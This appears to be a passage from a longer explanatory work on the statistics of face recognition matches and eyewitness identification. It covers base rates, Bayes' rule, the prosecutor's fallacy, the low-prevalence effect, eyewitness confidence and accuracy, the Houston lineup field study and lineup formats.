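The test photographs don't have to come from the same cameras as the case. Geradts calibrated a commercial system on artificial CCTV stills and applied it to real surveillance pictures of 130 people. The system achieved a Cllr of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 it achieved when calibrated on the real pictures. To get this result, he had to adjust each score according to how the same face scored against 600 others. Without the adjustment, Cllr was 0.13. With a different version of the adjustment, 4 to 7 per cent of the different-person pairs received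 ratios above 1, which count as evidence for a match. Geradts chose the successful version after comparing several, so somebody needs to repeat the test on other footage.

### The nearest lookalike

The different-person pairs in a calibration set are usually roughly random, but a search returns the most similar face in the gallery. In the invented example, 50 in 100,000 different-person pairs scored 0.47 or higher. If police search a gallery of 100,000 people and the culprit isn't among them, about 50 innocent people should reach that score. A top candidate at 0.48 would then be unremarkable, even though the table gives it a likelihood ratio of 200.

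The ratio of 200 is correct for a suspect whom police found by other means and then compared with the footage. For a candidate from a search, the laboratory can calibrate on top-ranked faces, using searches for people who are in the gallery and for people who aren't. The National Physical Laboratory's test produced data of this kind. Alternatively, an analyst can keep the ratio of 200 and use a base rate that reflects how many people the system searched. Doing neither is a mistake, and Geradts's artificial lookalikes show how serious it can be. Between 7 and 9 per cent of those pairs received likelihood ratios above 100.

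### Comparing scores with witnesses' confidence

Psychologists judge witnesses with a *confidence-accuracy curve*, which shows what share of identifications were correct at each level of confidence. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2024) drew the same kind of curve for a face recognition system, and they describe the comparison as the first attempt of its kind. They showed 237 people six surveillance videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings. Two perpetrators were Black, two Hispanic and two white, and half the videos were clear. After a distracting task of about 75 seconds, each participant looked at a six-person lineup, in which an innocent lookalike sometimes replaced the perpetrator, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

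The researchers ran FaceNet, an open-source system from 2015, on the same videos and lineups. It compared the perpetrator's face in the video frames with each lineup photograph by calculating the distance between their vectors. FaceNet separated guilty from innocent suspects better than the participants did.

| | Correct identifications | False identifications |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, clear video | 43% | 11% |
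| FaceNet, unclear video | 39% | 15% |
| Participants, clear video | 34% | 15% |
| Participants, unclear video | 24% | 28% |

The two curves had a similar shape. Participants were generally more accurate when they were more confident, and FaceNet was generally more accurate when the faces were closer. At distances below 1.1, all of its suspect identifications were correct.

This is encouraging, but FaceNet compared the images directly, while the participants relied on memory. There were only six perpetrators, and the researchers counted FaceNet's results frame by frame, so its perfect record at close distances could come largely from one or two videos in which the face was easy to see. A police search of several million photographs could also find an innocent person who looks far more like the perpetrator than the study's innocent suspects did. When other people rated how closely the lineup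 faces resembled the perpetrator, the averages ranged only from about 17 to 35 out of 100.

Later tests of match scores, which did not involve witnesses, support the general pattern but not the idea that a fixed score is always safe. High scores were reliable in the National Physical Laboratory's searches, but the threshold that Pangelinan and colleagues set using good photographs was almost useless on very poor ones.

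## How does the base rate change what a match is worth?

A likelihood ratio alone can't tell an officer how likely it is that he has the right man, because that also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also account for the match.

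### The same witness, different suspects

Suppose witnesses pick the suspect from a lineup 46 per cent of the time when he is guilty and 3 per cent of the time when he is innocent. The likelihood ratio of a pick is 0.46 / 0.03, or about 15.3. If half of all suspects are guilty, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 15.3 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If only one suspect in ten is guilty, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the probability falls to 63 per cent, even though the witnesses are just as accurate.

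The table compares these witnesses with a second group, who have weaker memories and pick 31 per cent of guilty suspects and 7 per cent of innocent ones.

| Share of suspects who are guilty | Probability of guilt after a pick, stronger witnesses | Probability of guilt after a pick, weaker witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 33% |
| 35% | 89% | 70% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% |
| 75% | 98% | 93% |

If a court wanted a 95 per cent probability of guilt from the identification alone, the share of suspects who are guilty would have to be at least 55 per cent for the stronger witnesses and at least 81 per cent for the weaker ones.

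Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, argue that the justice system controls this base rate and should treat it as part of the procedure, like the instructions a witness receives. Police raise the base rate when they demand more evidence before putting somebody in a lineup. The researchers used data from many published experiments to calculate how much the base rate would have to change to match the effect of each well-known lineup reform. They concluded that fairly modest changes can improve the reliability of identifications more than the reforms psychologists have studied most.

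The odds form shows why this is plausible. Suppose a reform cuts the weaker witnesses' picks of innocent suspects from 7 to 5 per cent without reducing their picks of guilty ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 4.4 to 6.2, and with a base rate of 35 per cent, the probability of guilt after a pick rises from 70 to 77 per cent. Police could achieve the same with the old lineup by raising the base rate to 43 per cent. A stricter evidence rule also spares some innocent people the lineup, but it means that some guilty suspects, against whom the police have only a hunch, never come before a witness.

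Police seem to have plenty of room to improve the evidence they gather before a lineup. McCoy and Katzman (2021), in *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure*, cite a 2011 survey in which 47 per cent of American officers said they would put someone in a lineup on no more than a hunch. In a study of Sacramento lineups, police had no other evidence against 47 per cent of the suspects. *Policy and procedure recommendations*, a 2020 review for the American Psychology-Law Society, calls for evidence-based suspicion before any identification procedure. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has proposed a tougher test, a "strong basis" to believe that the suspect committed the crime.

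### How many suspects in real lineups are guilty?

Police rarely learn for certain whether a suspect was guilty, so they can't directly count the lineups that contain a guilty suspect. Researchers can estimate the share from how often witnesses pick fillers, who are known to be innocent. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, analysed 348 six-person photo lineups from robbery cases in Houston. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times and a filler 104 times. In a fair lineup, a witness is as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any one of the fillers. Dividing 104 by the five fillers gives about 21, so no more than about 21 of the picked suspects should have been innocent. That leaves at least 93 guilty suspects, or 27 per cent of the lineups. The true share could be much higher, because witnesses fail to pick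 many guilty suspects.

To get from this minimum to an estimate, the researchers used a *signal detection model*. It assumes that each face in the lineup seems familiar to the witness to some degree. Familiarity follows one bell curve for innocent people and another, centred higher, for guilty suspects. The witness picks the most familiar face if its familiarity passes a threshold, and expresses more confidence if it passes a higher one. The mix of low-, medium- and high-confidence picks helps to distinguish a few well-remembered culprits from many poorly remembered ones. The model also has to assume that both curves have the same spread. Its best estimate was that 35 per cent of the Houston suspects were guilty.

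In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) call this the only quantitative estimate they know of for any real jurisdiction. They tested the method on an online experiment with 6,230 participants, hiding from the model which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated a base rate of 45 per cent when the true rate was 50 per cent, and 60 per cent when it was 61 per cent. When the true rate was 35 per cent, the model estimated 32 per cent for one lineup format and 37 per cent for the other.

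A broader test gave more mixed results. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* describes how another team pooled more than 10,000 decisions from 13 experiments. The model did well when about half the suspects were guilty, but tended to overestimate low base rates and underestimate high ones. In repeated samples of 1,000 decisions, the middle 80 per cent of its estimates spanned 15 to 20 percentage points. The Houston sample was about a third of that size, so the estimate of 35 per cent could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

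The model also failed when the suspect stood out from the fillers, and critics think this happened in Houston. An innocent suspect may have fitted the witness's description better than the fillers did, or the witness may already have seen his photograph on social media. To test the first possibility, the Houston team gave 30 of the lineups to people who had read only the description. These people picked the suspect 18 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent expected by chance. The test could not detect earlier exposure to a photograph, so Wixted and Mickes refitted the model to let innocent suspects seem more familiar than fillers, and got 35 per cent again. This weakens the objection, though 348 decisions may be too few to reveal a small bias.

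Base rates probably differ between police forces too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* reports that across 11 field studies covering 6,734 lineups, witnesses picked the suspect about 41 per cent of the time and a filler about 24 per cent. If those were all fair six-person lineups, at least 36 per cent of the suspects were guilty, compared with at least 27 per cent in Houston.

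### Searching a million faces

A police face search often starts without a suspect, so the base rate depends on who is in the gallery and how many people it holds. Suppose a system returns every entry that scores above its threshold, and falsely matches a stranger once in every million comparisons. There is a 50 per cent chance that the right person is in the gallery, and if he is, the system recognises him 90 per cent of the time.

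In 100 searches, the right person is in the gallery 50 times and the system finds him 45 times. Because the gallery has a million entries, each search also returns one innocent person on average, which adds 100 false matches. Of the 145 matches, 45 are correct, or 31 per cent.

| Gallery size | True matches in 100 searches | False matches in 100 searches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
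| 10,000 | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 19,000,000 | 45 | 1,900 | 2% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, each of the million entries has a one in two million chance of being the right person. The likelihood ratio of a match is 0.9 divided by one in a million, which is 900,000. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 0.45 to 1, or a 31 per cent chance that the candidate is the right person, so even with a likelihood ratio this high, the candidate is more likely innocent than not.

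The example assumes that each person appears in the gallery once, that all strangers are equally likely to match, and that the hit rate doesn't fall as the gallery grows. The averages in the table hold even if the comparisons aren't independent, but the spread of false matches across searches depends on whether they are. If they were independent, about 63 per cent of searches of the million faces would return at least one innocent person. In practice every comparison in a search uses the same probe, so a blurred picture might produce dozens of false matches and a sharp one none.

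The share of matches that are true also depends on which candidates the system returns. If it returned only the highest-scoring entry above the threshold, and the right face always outscored the wrong ones, about 56 per cent of matches in the gallery of a million would be true, again assuming independence.

A false match rate of one in a million is pessimistic for good photographs. The best recent mugshot test had about one false match in every 300 searches for people who weren't in the database. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, more than 99 per cent of matches would be true. But that rate doesn't apply to a picture like the one in Robert Dillon's case.

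Searching a smaller gallery helps only if police have a reason to think the culprit is in it. If they kept 10,000 of the million entries at random, the chance that he was among them would fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the share of matches that were true would go back to 31 per cent. A list of people who had ordered from the restaurant that night, by contrast, would be small and also fairly likely to include him.

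A detective who put every match from the gallery of a million into a lineup would start with a base rate of 31 per cent, slightly below the Houston estimate. A pick by the stronger witnesses would raise this to 87 per cent if they picked innocent candidates only 3 per cent of the time. But these candidates all resemble the culprit, so witnesses will pick innocent ones more often than that. If they did so 20 per cent of the time, the probability of guilt after a pick would be only 51 per cent.

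### The prosecutor's fallacy

The *prosecutor's fallacy* confuses the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the match. A prosecutor would commit it by telling a jury that, because the system falsely matches only one person in a million, there is only a one in a million chance that the defendant is innocent. In the gallery of a million, the probability that he is innocent given the match is 69 per cent.

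Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake. They might argue that about 60 people in a country of 60 million would match by chance, so the match shows almost nothing. This ignores any other evidence against the defendant. If police already had reason to suspect him before they compared his face with the footage, he was more likely than a random resident to be the person in it, and the match could be very strong evidence.

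One remedy is to use *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases instead of conditional probabilities. "Of every 145 people this kind of search returns, 45 are the right person" already includes the base rate, so the listener doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule. Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*, gave criminal case files with a DNA match to law students and to professionals who would soon qualify as judges. When the files stated probabilities, 13 per cent of the professionals and fewer than 1 per cent of the students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA. With natural frequencies, 68 per cent of the professionals and 44 per cent of the students did, and guilty verdicts fell from 45 to 32 per cent among the professionals and from 55 to 33 per cent among the students.

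The usual benefit is smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, found that natural frequencies raised the average share of correct answers from about 4 to 24 per cent, so most people still got the problem wrong.

Understanding base rates may not change what police do. McCoy and Katzman describe an experiment by Katzman and Margaret Bull Kovera in which officers read an explanation of how the base rate affects the accuracy of identifications. The explanation did not change their choices, and 58 per cent were still willing to hold an identification procedure without any prior evidence. McCoy and Katzman conclude that police departments need a rule, such as requiring a supervisor to approve a written statement of the evidence. That seems right for lineups, where the officer's choice sets the base rate.

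### Missing the rare impostor

The base rate also affects how well people check faces themselves. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed about 25 per cent of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 per cent when only 10 per cent of pairs were mismatched (reported in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*). Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

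Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from making more errors on whichever kind of case is rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked security professionals who had checked identity cards for at least a year, and people without that experience, to compare faces with cards. Both groups accepted more fake cards when fakes were rare, and rejected more genuine cards when genuine ones were rare. The first experiment had only 24 professionals, too few to rule out a modest advantage, but two further experiments also found no difference between the groups. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in 111 forensic science trainees and 114 novices.

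The effect seems to arise because people require less similarity before they accept a match. Haste is probably not the cause, since Weatherford and colleagues report that extra time, warnings about errors and bursts of frequent mismatches have all failed to cure the effect in face matching. Requiring less similarity is partly sensible, because by Bayes' rule a match is more likely to be true when mismatches are rare. It can reduce the total number of errors, but more of the remaining errors will be accepted impostors, whom the check is meant to catch.

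Officers at real checkpoints may miss fake identity cards more often than participants did in the experiments. *You shall not pass* (2020) suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of passengers present a fake card, and its participants already made more errors on the rarer type of pair when that type made up 20 per cent of the total. An officer who reviews live face recognition alerts could likewise miss the false ones, since only about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false. By contrast, nearly all the faces on a long candidate list are wrong, so the reviewer's more likely mistake may be to reject the right one.

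### Who should supply the prior?

A face recognition system can't work out the prior odds from the pictures, so a laboratory could report only the likelihood ratio and leave those odds to the police or the court. This would keep the laboratory within its expertise, but an officer who receives a ratio of 200 may read it as odds of 200 to 1 that he has the right man. That reading would be correct only if the prior odds were even.

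Alternatively, a police force could use its own records to calculate the average rate at which candidates from similar searches proved to be the right person. Wixted and Mickes suggest using the Houston figure in this way, as a starting point for argument between prosecution and defence. But the evidence in a particular case may justify a probability well above or below that average. The force would also need to establish which past matches were correct, using only evidence that doesn't depend on the face match. If it accepted arrests or lineup picks as confirmation, Dillon's match would have counted as correct until prosecutors dropped the case.

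Analysts can try several base rates instead of choosing one. The Houston team calculated the probability of guilt for base rates of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. High-confidence witness identifications remained reliable at all three, while the reliability of hesitant ones varied widely. A similar calculation for a face match would show an officer whether the base rate matters to his decision.

If a screen displays a posterior probability, it should also show the prior used to calculate it. An officer who has learned from experience that most alerts are right may already accept matches more readily. If he then relies on a percentage that includes the same base rate, he could count the base rate twice.

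A more serious objection is that a displayed prior could reflect biased policing. McCoy and Katzman describe New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which about 2.4 million street stops between 2009 and 2012 led to only 150,000 arrests. A federal court found in 2013 that officers had made many stops without reasonable suspicion of the person stopped, and had concentrated stops in neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to racial minorities. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime but police stop far more people in one, they will probably record more arrests there. A prior based on those records would make the same face match look stronger against that neighbourhood's residents, which could lead to more arrests and an even higher prior.

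The bias also affects the gallery. If police arrest and photograph more innocent people from one neighbourhood, a search is more likely to match one of them falsely. A match to somebody who lives there may then deserve less confidence, even though the arrest records suggest it deserves more.

If the display leaves out the prior, the officer will supply his own, which may be just as biased and which nobody else can check. It is safer to display a prior based on the size of the gallery, the type of image and the audited results of similar searches, but not on the candidate's race, neighbourhood or criminal record. Some bias would remain, because past arrests largely determine whose faces are in the gallery.

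## When does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy?

The calculations above gave every pick from a lineup the same likelihood ratio, whether the witness was certain or close to guessing. If confident witnesses are right more often, their picks should have a higher ratio, but many American courts doubt that they are. New Jersey courts instruct jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", and Georgia's supreme court has advised trial judges not to mention a witness's certainty as a factor.

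Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that these courts have drawn the wrong lesson from the research. They conclude that confidence is highly informative if police run the lineup properly and record the witness's confidence at the first identification. In a commentary, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) expected the collaboration to surprise many colleagues because Wixted and Wells had backed rival ways of measuring how well lineups work.

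### From correlations to accuracy rates

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged or filmed crime, look at a lineup that may or may not contain the culprit, and say how sure they are of their choice. Early researchers usually found a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a moderately strong correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked somebody, the only ones who would testify against the person they picked. Later papers still often cited the review as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

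The correlation is also a misleading measure, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996. Suppose half the witnesses in a group are 70 per cent confident and 70 per cent of them are right, while the other half are 80 per cent confident and 80 per cent of them are right. Their calibration is perfect, yet the correlation is only 0.12. If half are 10 per cent confident and half 90 per cent, and calibration is again perfect, the correlation is 0.80. The correlation depends heavily on how widely confidence varies among witnesses, which is irrelevant to a jury judging a single witness.

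Researchers therefore began to plot the share of correct picks at each level of confidence. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, 27 per cent of picks were correct when witnesses were 0 to 20 per cent confident, and 85 per cent were correct when they were 90 to 100 per cent confident. Confidence was a useful guide, but the most confident witnesses looked overconfident. The American Psychological Association made this point to a court in 2014, citing research in which as many as 40 per cent of the witnesses who picked somebody were wrong despite being at least 90 per cent confident.

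### Why picks of fillers count separately

Calibration studies count a pick of a filler as an error. This makes sense for studying witnesses, who did choose the wrong person. But the police won't charge a filler. A court hears from a witness who picked the suspect, and it needs to know how often such witnesses are right:

suspect-identification accuracy = guilty suspects picked ÷ all suspects picked

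Most experiments don't name an innocent suspect in the lineups that lack the culprit, so researchers estimate how many picks would fall on one by dividing the total picks from those lineups by the number of people in each. This assumes that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect as often as anyone else in the lineup. Suppose 85 highly confident witnesses correctly pick the culprit, and 15 equally confident witnesses pick somebody from a six-person lineup without him. Calibration is 85 per cent. But only a sixth of the 15 wrong picks, or 2.5, should fall on an innocent suspect, so suspect-identification accuracy is 85 / 87.5, or 97 per cent. By the same arithmetic, calibration figures of 75 to 90 per cent correspond to accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent.

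Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of 15 experiments with comparable confidence scales, counting only identifications of suspects. When witnesses were 90 to 100 per cent confident, an average of 97.1 per cent of these identifications were correct, with individual experiments ranging from 94.2 to 99.7 per cent. At 0 to 20 per cent confidence, the average was 63.7 per cent, with a range from 37.5 to 83.3. Most of the experiments put the culprit in half of the lineups, so random picking would have scored 50 per cent. Even when Wixted and Wells counted filler picks as errors, the witnesses' average calibration was almost perfect.

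Data were also available from three of the 30 older experiments in the 1995 review. In these, suspect identifications were 97 per cent correct at the highest level of confidence and 61 per cent correct at the lowest, even though the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37.

Dividing by the size of the lineup is reasonable only if every face in it is a plausible choice. *Reflector variables in augmented reality lineups* (2024) reports an experiment in which adults correctly picked the culprit 100 times and made 77 picks from eight-person lineups without him. Dividing the 77 by eight gives a suspect-identification accuracy of 91 per cent. But the wrong picks clustered on a few faces, as if each lineup had fewer than five plausible members, and dividing by that smaller number gives 86 per cent. If every wrong pick fell on the suspect, it would be right not to divide,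 and accuracy would be 56.5 per cent. These figures cover all levels of confidence, so they don't contradict the 97 per cent, but they show that it applies only to fair lineups.

A filler pick is some evidence that the suspect is innocent, because it suggests that somebody else in the lineup looks more like the culprit. Police have often failed to record these picks. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, people running a lineup recorded every pick when they didn't know who the suspect was, but commonly left out filler picks when they did.

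### The five "pristine" conditions

Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to lineups that meet five conditions, which they call pristine. A committee of psychologists had recommended all five in 1998.

| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Each lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else is a filler | A witness who guesses is certain to land on a suspect |
| The suspect does not stand out | The witness picks the only person who fits the description |
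| The officer warns that the culprit may not be there | The witness feels obliged to choose somebody |
| The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is | The officer steers the choice or boosts the witness's confidence, perhaps without realising it |
| The officer records the witness's confidence at once | Later events inflate the confidence before anybody writes it down |

Several of these errors occurred in the case of Ronald Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The victim, Jennifer Thompson, first picked him from photographs that all showed suspects, so no choice would have been obviously wrong. She hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and by the trial she was certain.

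Quinlivan and colleagues found that warning witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup had much less effect if someone had earlier suggested that he would be. The suggestion made mistaken picks more common, and the witnesses who made them were more confident.

Researchers have studied lineup fairness more closely than the other four conditions. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, suspect identifications made with the highest confidence were 100 per cent correct with fair lineups and 80 per cent correct with biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange filmed culprits with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 66 per cent when only the suspect had the feature, and about 86 per cent when everyone had it or it was hidden. Wixted and Wells say they cannot explain why even the 86 per cent is well below the usual 97. They also say that nobody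 had yet measured in detail how much breaking the other conditions lowers confident witnesses' accuracy.

Choosing fillers who fit the witness's description may not be enough when police found the suspect through a sketch or a surveillance still. These images lead police to people who resemble the culprit, and an innocent person found this way will stand out among fillers who match only a verbal description. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police found him using a sketch based on the victim's memory. The real attacker looked strikingly like him. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend choosing fillers who resemble the sketch or still as well as fitting the description. Adding fillers who look nothing like the culprit can even make witnesses more confident when they pick an innocent lookalike.

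### What the 2020 review added

The American Psychology-Law Society's 2020 review kept the earlier advice on fillers, warnings, blind administration and confidence statements, and added five recommendations. The first is to interview the witness before any lineup, so that the suspect's photograph cannot influence the witness's description of the culprit or account of how well they saw him.

The second is to have evidence against a suspect before putting him in a lineup, which raises the base rate. The third is to record the whole procedure on video. In Christopher Gatlin's case, a body-camera recording revealed how a detective had steered the victim's choice. A recording also preserves hesitation that a written statement might leave out.

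The fourth recommendation is not to repeat an identification with the same witness and suspect. The second time, the suspect may look familiar because the witness saw him in the first lineup, and the witness may be unable to distinguish that familiarity from a memory of the crime. The fifth is to avoid *showups* where possible and to run them more carefully where they are necessary. In a showup, police present a single person, often minutes after a crime, and ask the witness whether he is the culprit. There are no fillers, so every mistaken identification is of the suspect.

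In 2020 the National Policing Institute surveyed American police agencies, and 84 per cent of those that used photo lineups said they recorded the witness's confidence. For showups the figure was 72 per cent, down from 85 per cent in 2013. More than half of the responding agencies didn't know of the recent evidence that initial confidence predicts accuracy. Only 187 agencies (22 per cent) replied, and they may be more interested in the subject than those that didn't.

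### The Houston field study

Volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers, so it helps to check the results against real cases. The best evidence on confidence comes from the same 348 Houston lineups that Wixted and colleagues used to estimate the base rate. They date from 2013, and each suspect was a stranger to the witness. Each lineup had six photographs, and the investigator who ran it did not know which one showed the suspect. Witnesses saw the photographs together in 187 lineups and one at a time in 161. Those who picked somebody then described their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative", which the researchers treated as high, medium and low confidence.

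The witnesses look unreliable overall, because they picked fillers (104 times) nearly as often as suspects (114 times), but their reliability looks different when the picks are split by confidence.

| Confidence | Suspect picks | Filler picks | Minimum share of picked suspects who were guilty | Estimate from a guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 95% | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 76% | 87% |
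| Low | 15 | 54 | 28% | 64% |

The minimum in the fourth column comes from dividing the filler picks by five, as in the last section. Witnesses picked fillers with high confidence 17 times, which implies that three or four of the 71 suspects were innocent, so at least 95 per cent of the 71 were probably guilty. This calculation needs no assumption about the base rate, although chance could easily shift the result by a few percentage points.

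It gives only a minimum, because some witnesses pick a filler when the culprit is in the lineup. The researchers used two models to go further. The simpler one assumes that a witness who sees the culprit recognises him with probability p. Witnesses who don't recognise anybody guess with probability g, and a guess is equally likely to fall on any of the six faces. If half of the lineups, or 174, contained the culprit, the totals in Houston give p = 0.54 and g = 0.49. The number of innocent suspects picked is then

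174 × 0.49 ÷ 6 = 14.2

The other 99.8 of the 114 suspects picked, or 88 per cent, were guilty. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each level of confidence. Real witnesses do seem to guess. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (2026) points to the surprisingly large number who identify fillers even though a real investigation depends on their answer.

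The second model, the signal detection model described earlier, put accuracy at about 97 per cent for high confidence and closer to 50 per cent for low confidence. The two models' estimates differ for hesitant witnesses, whose accuracy depends much more on the base rate, but are similar for confident ones. This similarity is unsurprising because the filler picks alone imply that confident witnesses' accuracy could not be much lower.

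Two other findings support this conclusion. Officers reported independent evidence of guilt against 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses picked, but in only 67 of the 130 cases where the witness picked nobody. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the officers judged for themselves what counted as evidence, and some may have searched harder after a positive identification. In an earlier field study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses made 26 picks quickly and with complete certainty from lineups of strangers, and 25 of those picks were of the suspect. Random picking would have chosen the suspect about four times.

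The Houston estimates also resemble results from an experiment in which the truth was known. In 2025, Wixted and Mickes compared them with the online study of 6,230 people they had used to test their base-rate estimate. High-confidence suspect identifications were about 97 per cent correct in both. However, if the Houston suspects tended to stand out from the fillers, more innocent suspects were identified than the filler picks suggest. The evidence that the suspects did not stand out is reasonably good but not conclusive, as the last section explained.

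### All at once or one at a time?

A *simultaneous* lineup shows the witness all the faces together. In 1985, Lindsay and Wells proposed the *sequential* lineup, in which the witness sees one face at a time and decides on each. They wanted to stop witnesses from simply choosing whichever face looked most like the culprit. Many experiments seemed to show that it worked, and by 2013 about 30 per cent of American police agencies had adopted it, at least as an option, according to *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018).

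The case for sequential lineups rested on the *diagnosticity ratio*, the share of guilty suspects witnesses pick divided by the share of innocent suspects they pick. If witnesses pick 70 per cent of guilty suspects and 6 per cent of innocent ones, the ratio is 11.7. The best argument for using this ratio is that it is the likelihood ratio a court needs to apply Bayes' rule.

But the ratio can be a bad way to choose between procedures, because it also rises when witnesses become more cautious. Suppose police show a witness one suspect, and the average guilty suspect seems more familiar than the average innocent one by 1.5 standard deviations. A witness with a moderate threshold might pick 69 per cent of guilty suspects and 16 per cent of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.4. With the same memory and a stricter threshold, she might pick 31 per cent and 2.3 per cent, a ratio of nearly 14. She is no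 better at telling guilty from innocent, and she misses more than half of the guilty suspects she would have picked before. Sequential lineups will therefore look better than they are if they only make witnesses more reluctant to choose.

Wixted and Mickes prefer a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Researchers plot the share of guilty suspects picked against the share of innocent suspects picked, first counting only the most confident picks and then adding less and less confident ones. Making witnesses more cautious moves the results along the same curve, while helping them tell guilty suspects from innocent ones raises the whole curve. Researchers compare procedures by the area under their curves.

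Wells and his colleagues object that a witness has three options (pick the suspect, pick a filler or pick nobody), while an ROC curve can represent only two, so researchers usually combine filler picks with rejections. In a fair lineup, the fillers attract mistaken picks that might otherwise fall on an innocent suspect, which Wells calls *filler siphoning*. This can raise the curve even when the witnesses' memories are no better. In one set of data, the area under the curve was larger for fair lineups than for biased ones when only suspect picks were counted, but smaller when filler picks were also counted as false picks.

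Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that police want to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, and that picking a filler, who is known to be innocent, puts nobody at risk. They add that the diagnosticity ratio ignores filler picks too. Their reply seems right when a police force is choosing a procedure, since it hardly matters whether an innocent suspect escapes because the witness has a better memory or because she picked a filler instead. Wells's objection is stronger when a researcher wants to know what happens in the witness's mind. Once a witness has made an identification, a court still needs the likelihood ratio, preferably calculated for that witness's level of confidence.

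The recent evidence slightly favours simultaneous lineups. In Houston, the model's estimate of the gap in familiarity between guilty and innocent suspects was 2.93 standard deviations for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. This advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed 65 witnesses who had already seen a photograph of the suspect, had been drinking or had not been wearing their glasses. The much larger online study found a smaller but clear advantage for simultaneous lineups, 1.96 against 1.69, and almost the same rate of false identifications for both formats.

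Most American police seem to have chosen sequential lineups instead. In the 2020 survey, 61 per cent of agencies said they used sequential lineups and 24 per cent simultaneous ones. About two-thirds did not know that recent research had found no advantage for the sequential method. The choice of format probably matters less than recording the witness's confidence. In Houston, the estimated accuracy at each level of confidence was very similar for the two formats.

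### How far can a court trust a confident witness?

A witness who barely saw the culprit might still be sure of her choice. In the online study, participants saw the culprit at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Highly confident identifications stayed very accurate at most distances, but their accuracy fell to 89 per cent at 210 feet. In a similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, accuracy fell much more sharply, from about 97 per cent at 3 metres to 63 per cent at 20 metres.

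Wixted and Mickes answer that such errors are rare because witnesses adjust to a bad view. They suggest that people who know they saw little need a stronger feeling of recognition before they say they are certain. Consistent with this explanation, a third of the participants confidently picked a suspect after seeing the culprit from 10 feet, but fewer than 3 per cent did so at 210 feet. In the other experiment, only 19 of 1,194 participants made a confident suspect identification at 20 metres, so the figure of 63 per cent is imprecise.

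This is reassuring about witnesses as a group but much less so for an individual defendant. A trial is likely to involve the unusual witness who was confident, not one of the many who had doubts and picked nobody. If she saw the culprit in conditions as poor as those at 20 metres, her identification may be far less than 97 per cent likely to be correct, even if few other people would be as confident. It therefore makes sense to ask how well she could see as well as how confident she was.

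Wixted and Wells's conclusion also leaves out several kinds of witness. Confidence may predict accuracy less well for children of about 13 or younger and for people who later report how sure they were at the time. It is also less informative when a witness says the culprit is not in the lineup.

The most practical objection is that many police forces don't run pristine lineups. Wixted and Wells agree that their findings on confident witnesses can't yet be applied to places that haven't made the reforms. But Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argue, in a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, that confidence can indicate accuracy even under worse conditions, and that a jury may learn more from it than from knowing whether the lineup was pristine. Confident witnesses were more accurate than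 hesitant ones in some unfair lineups, but an accuracy of 66 or 80 per cent at the highest confidence is a poor basis for sending somebody to prison.

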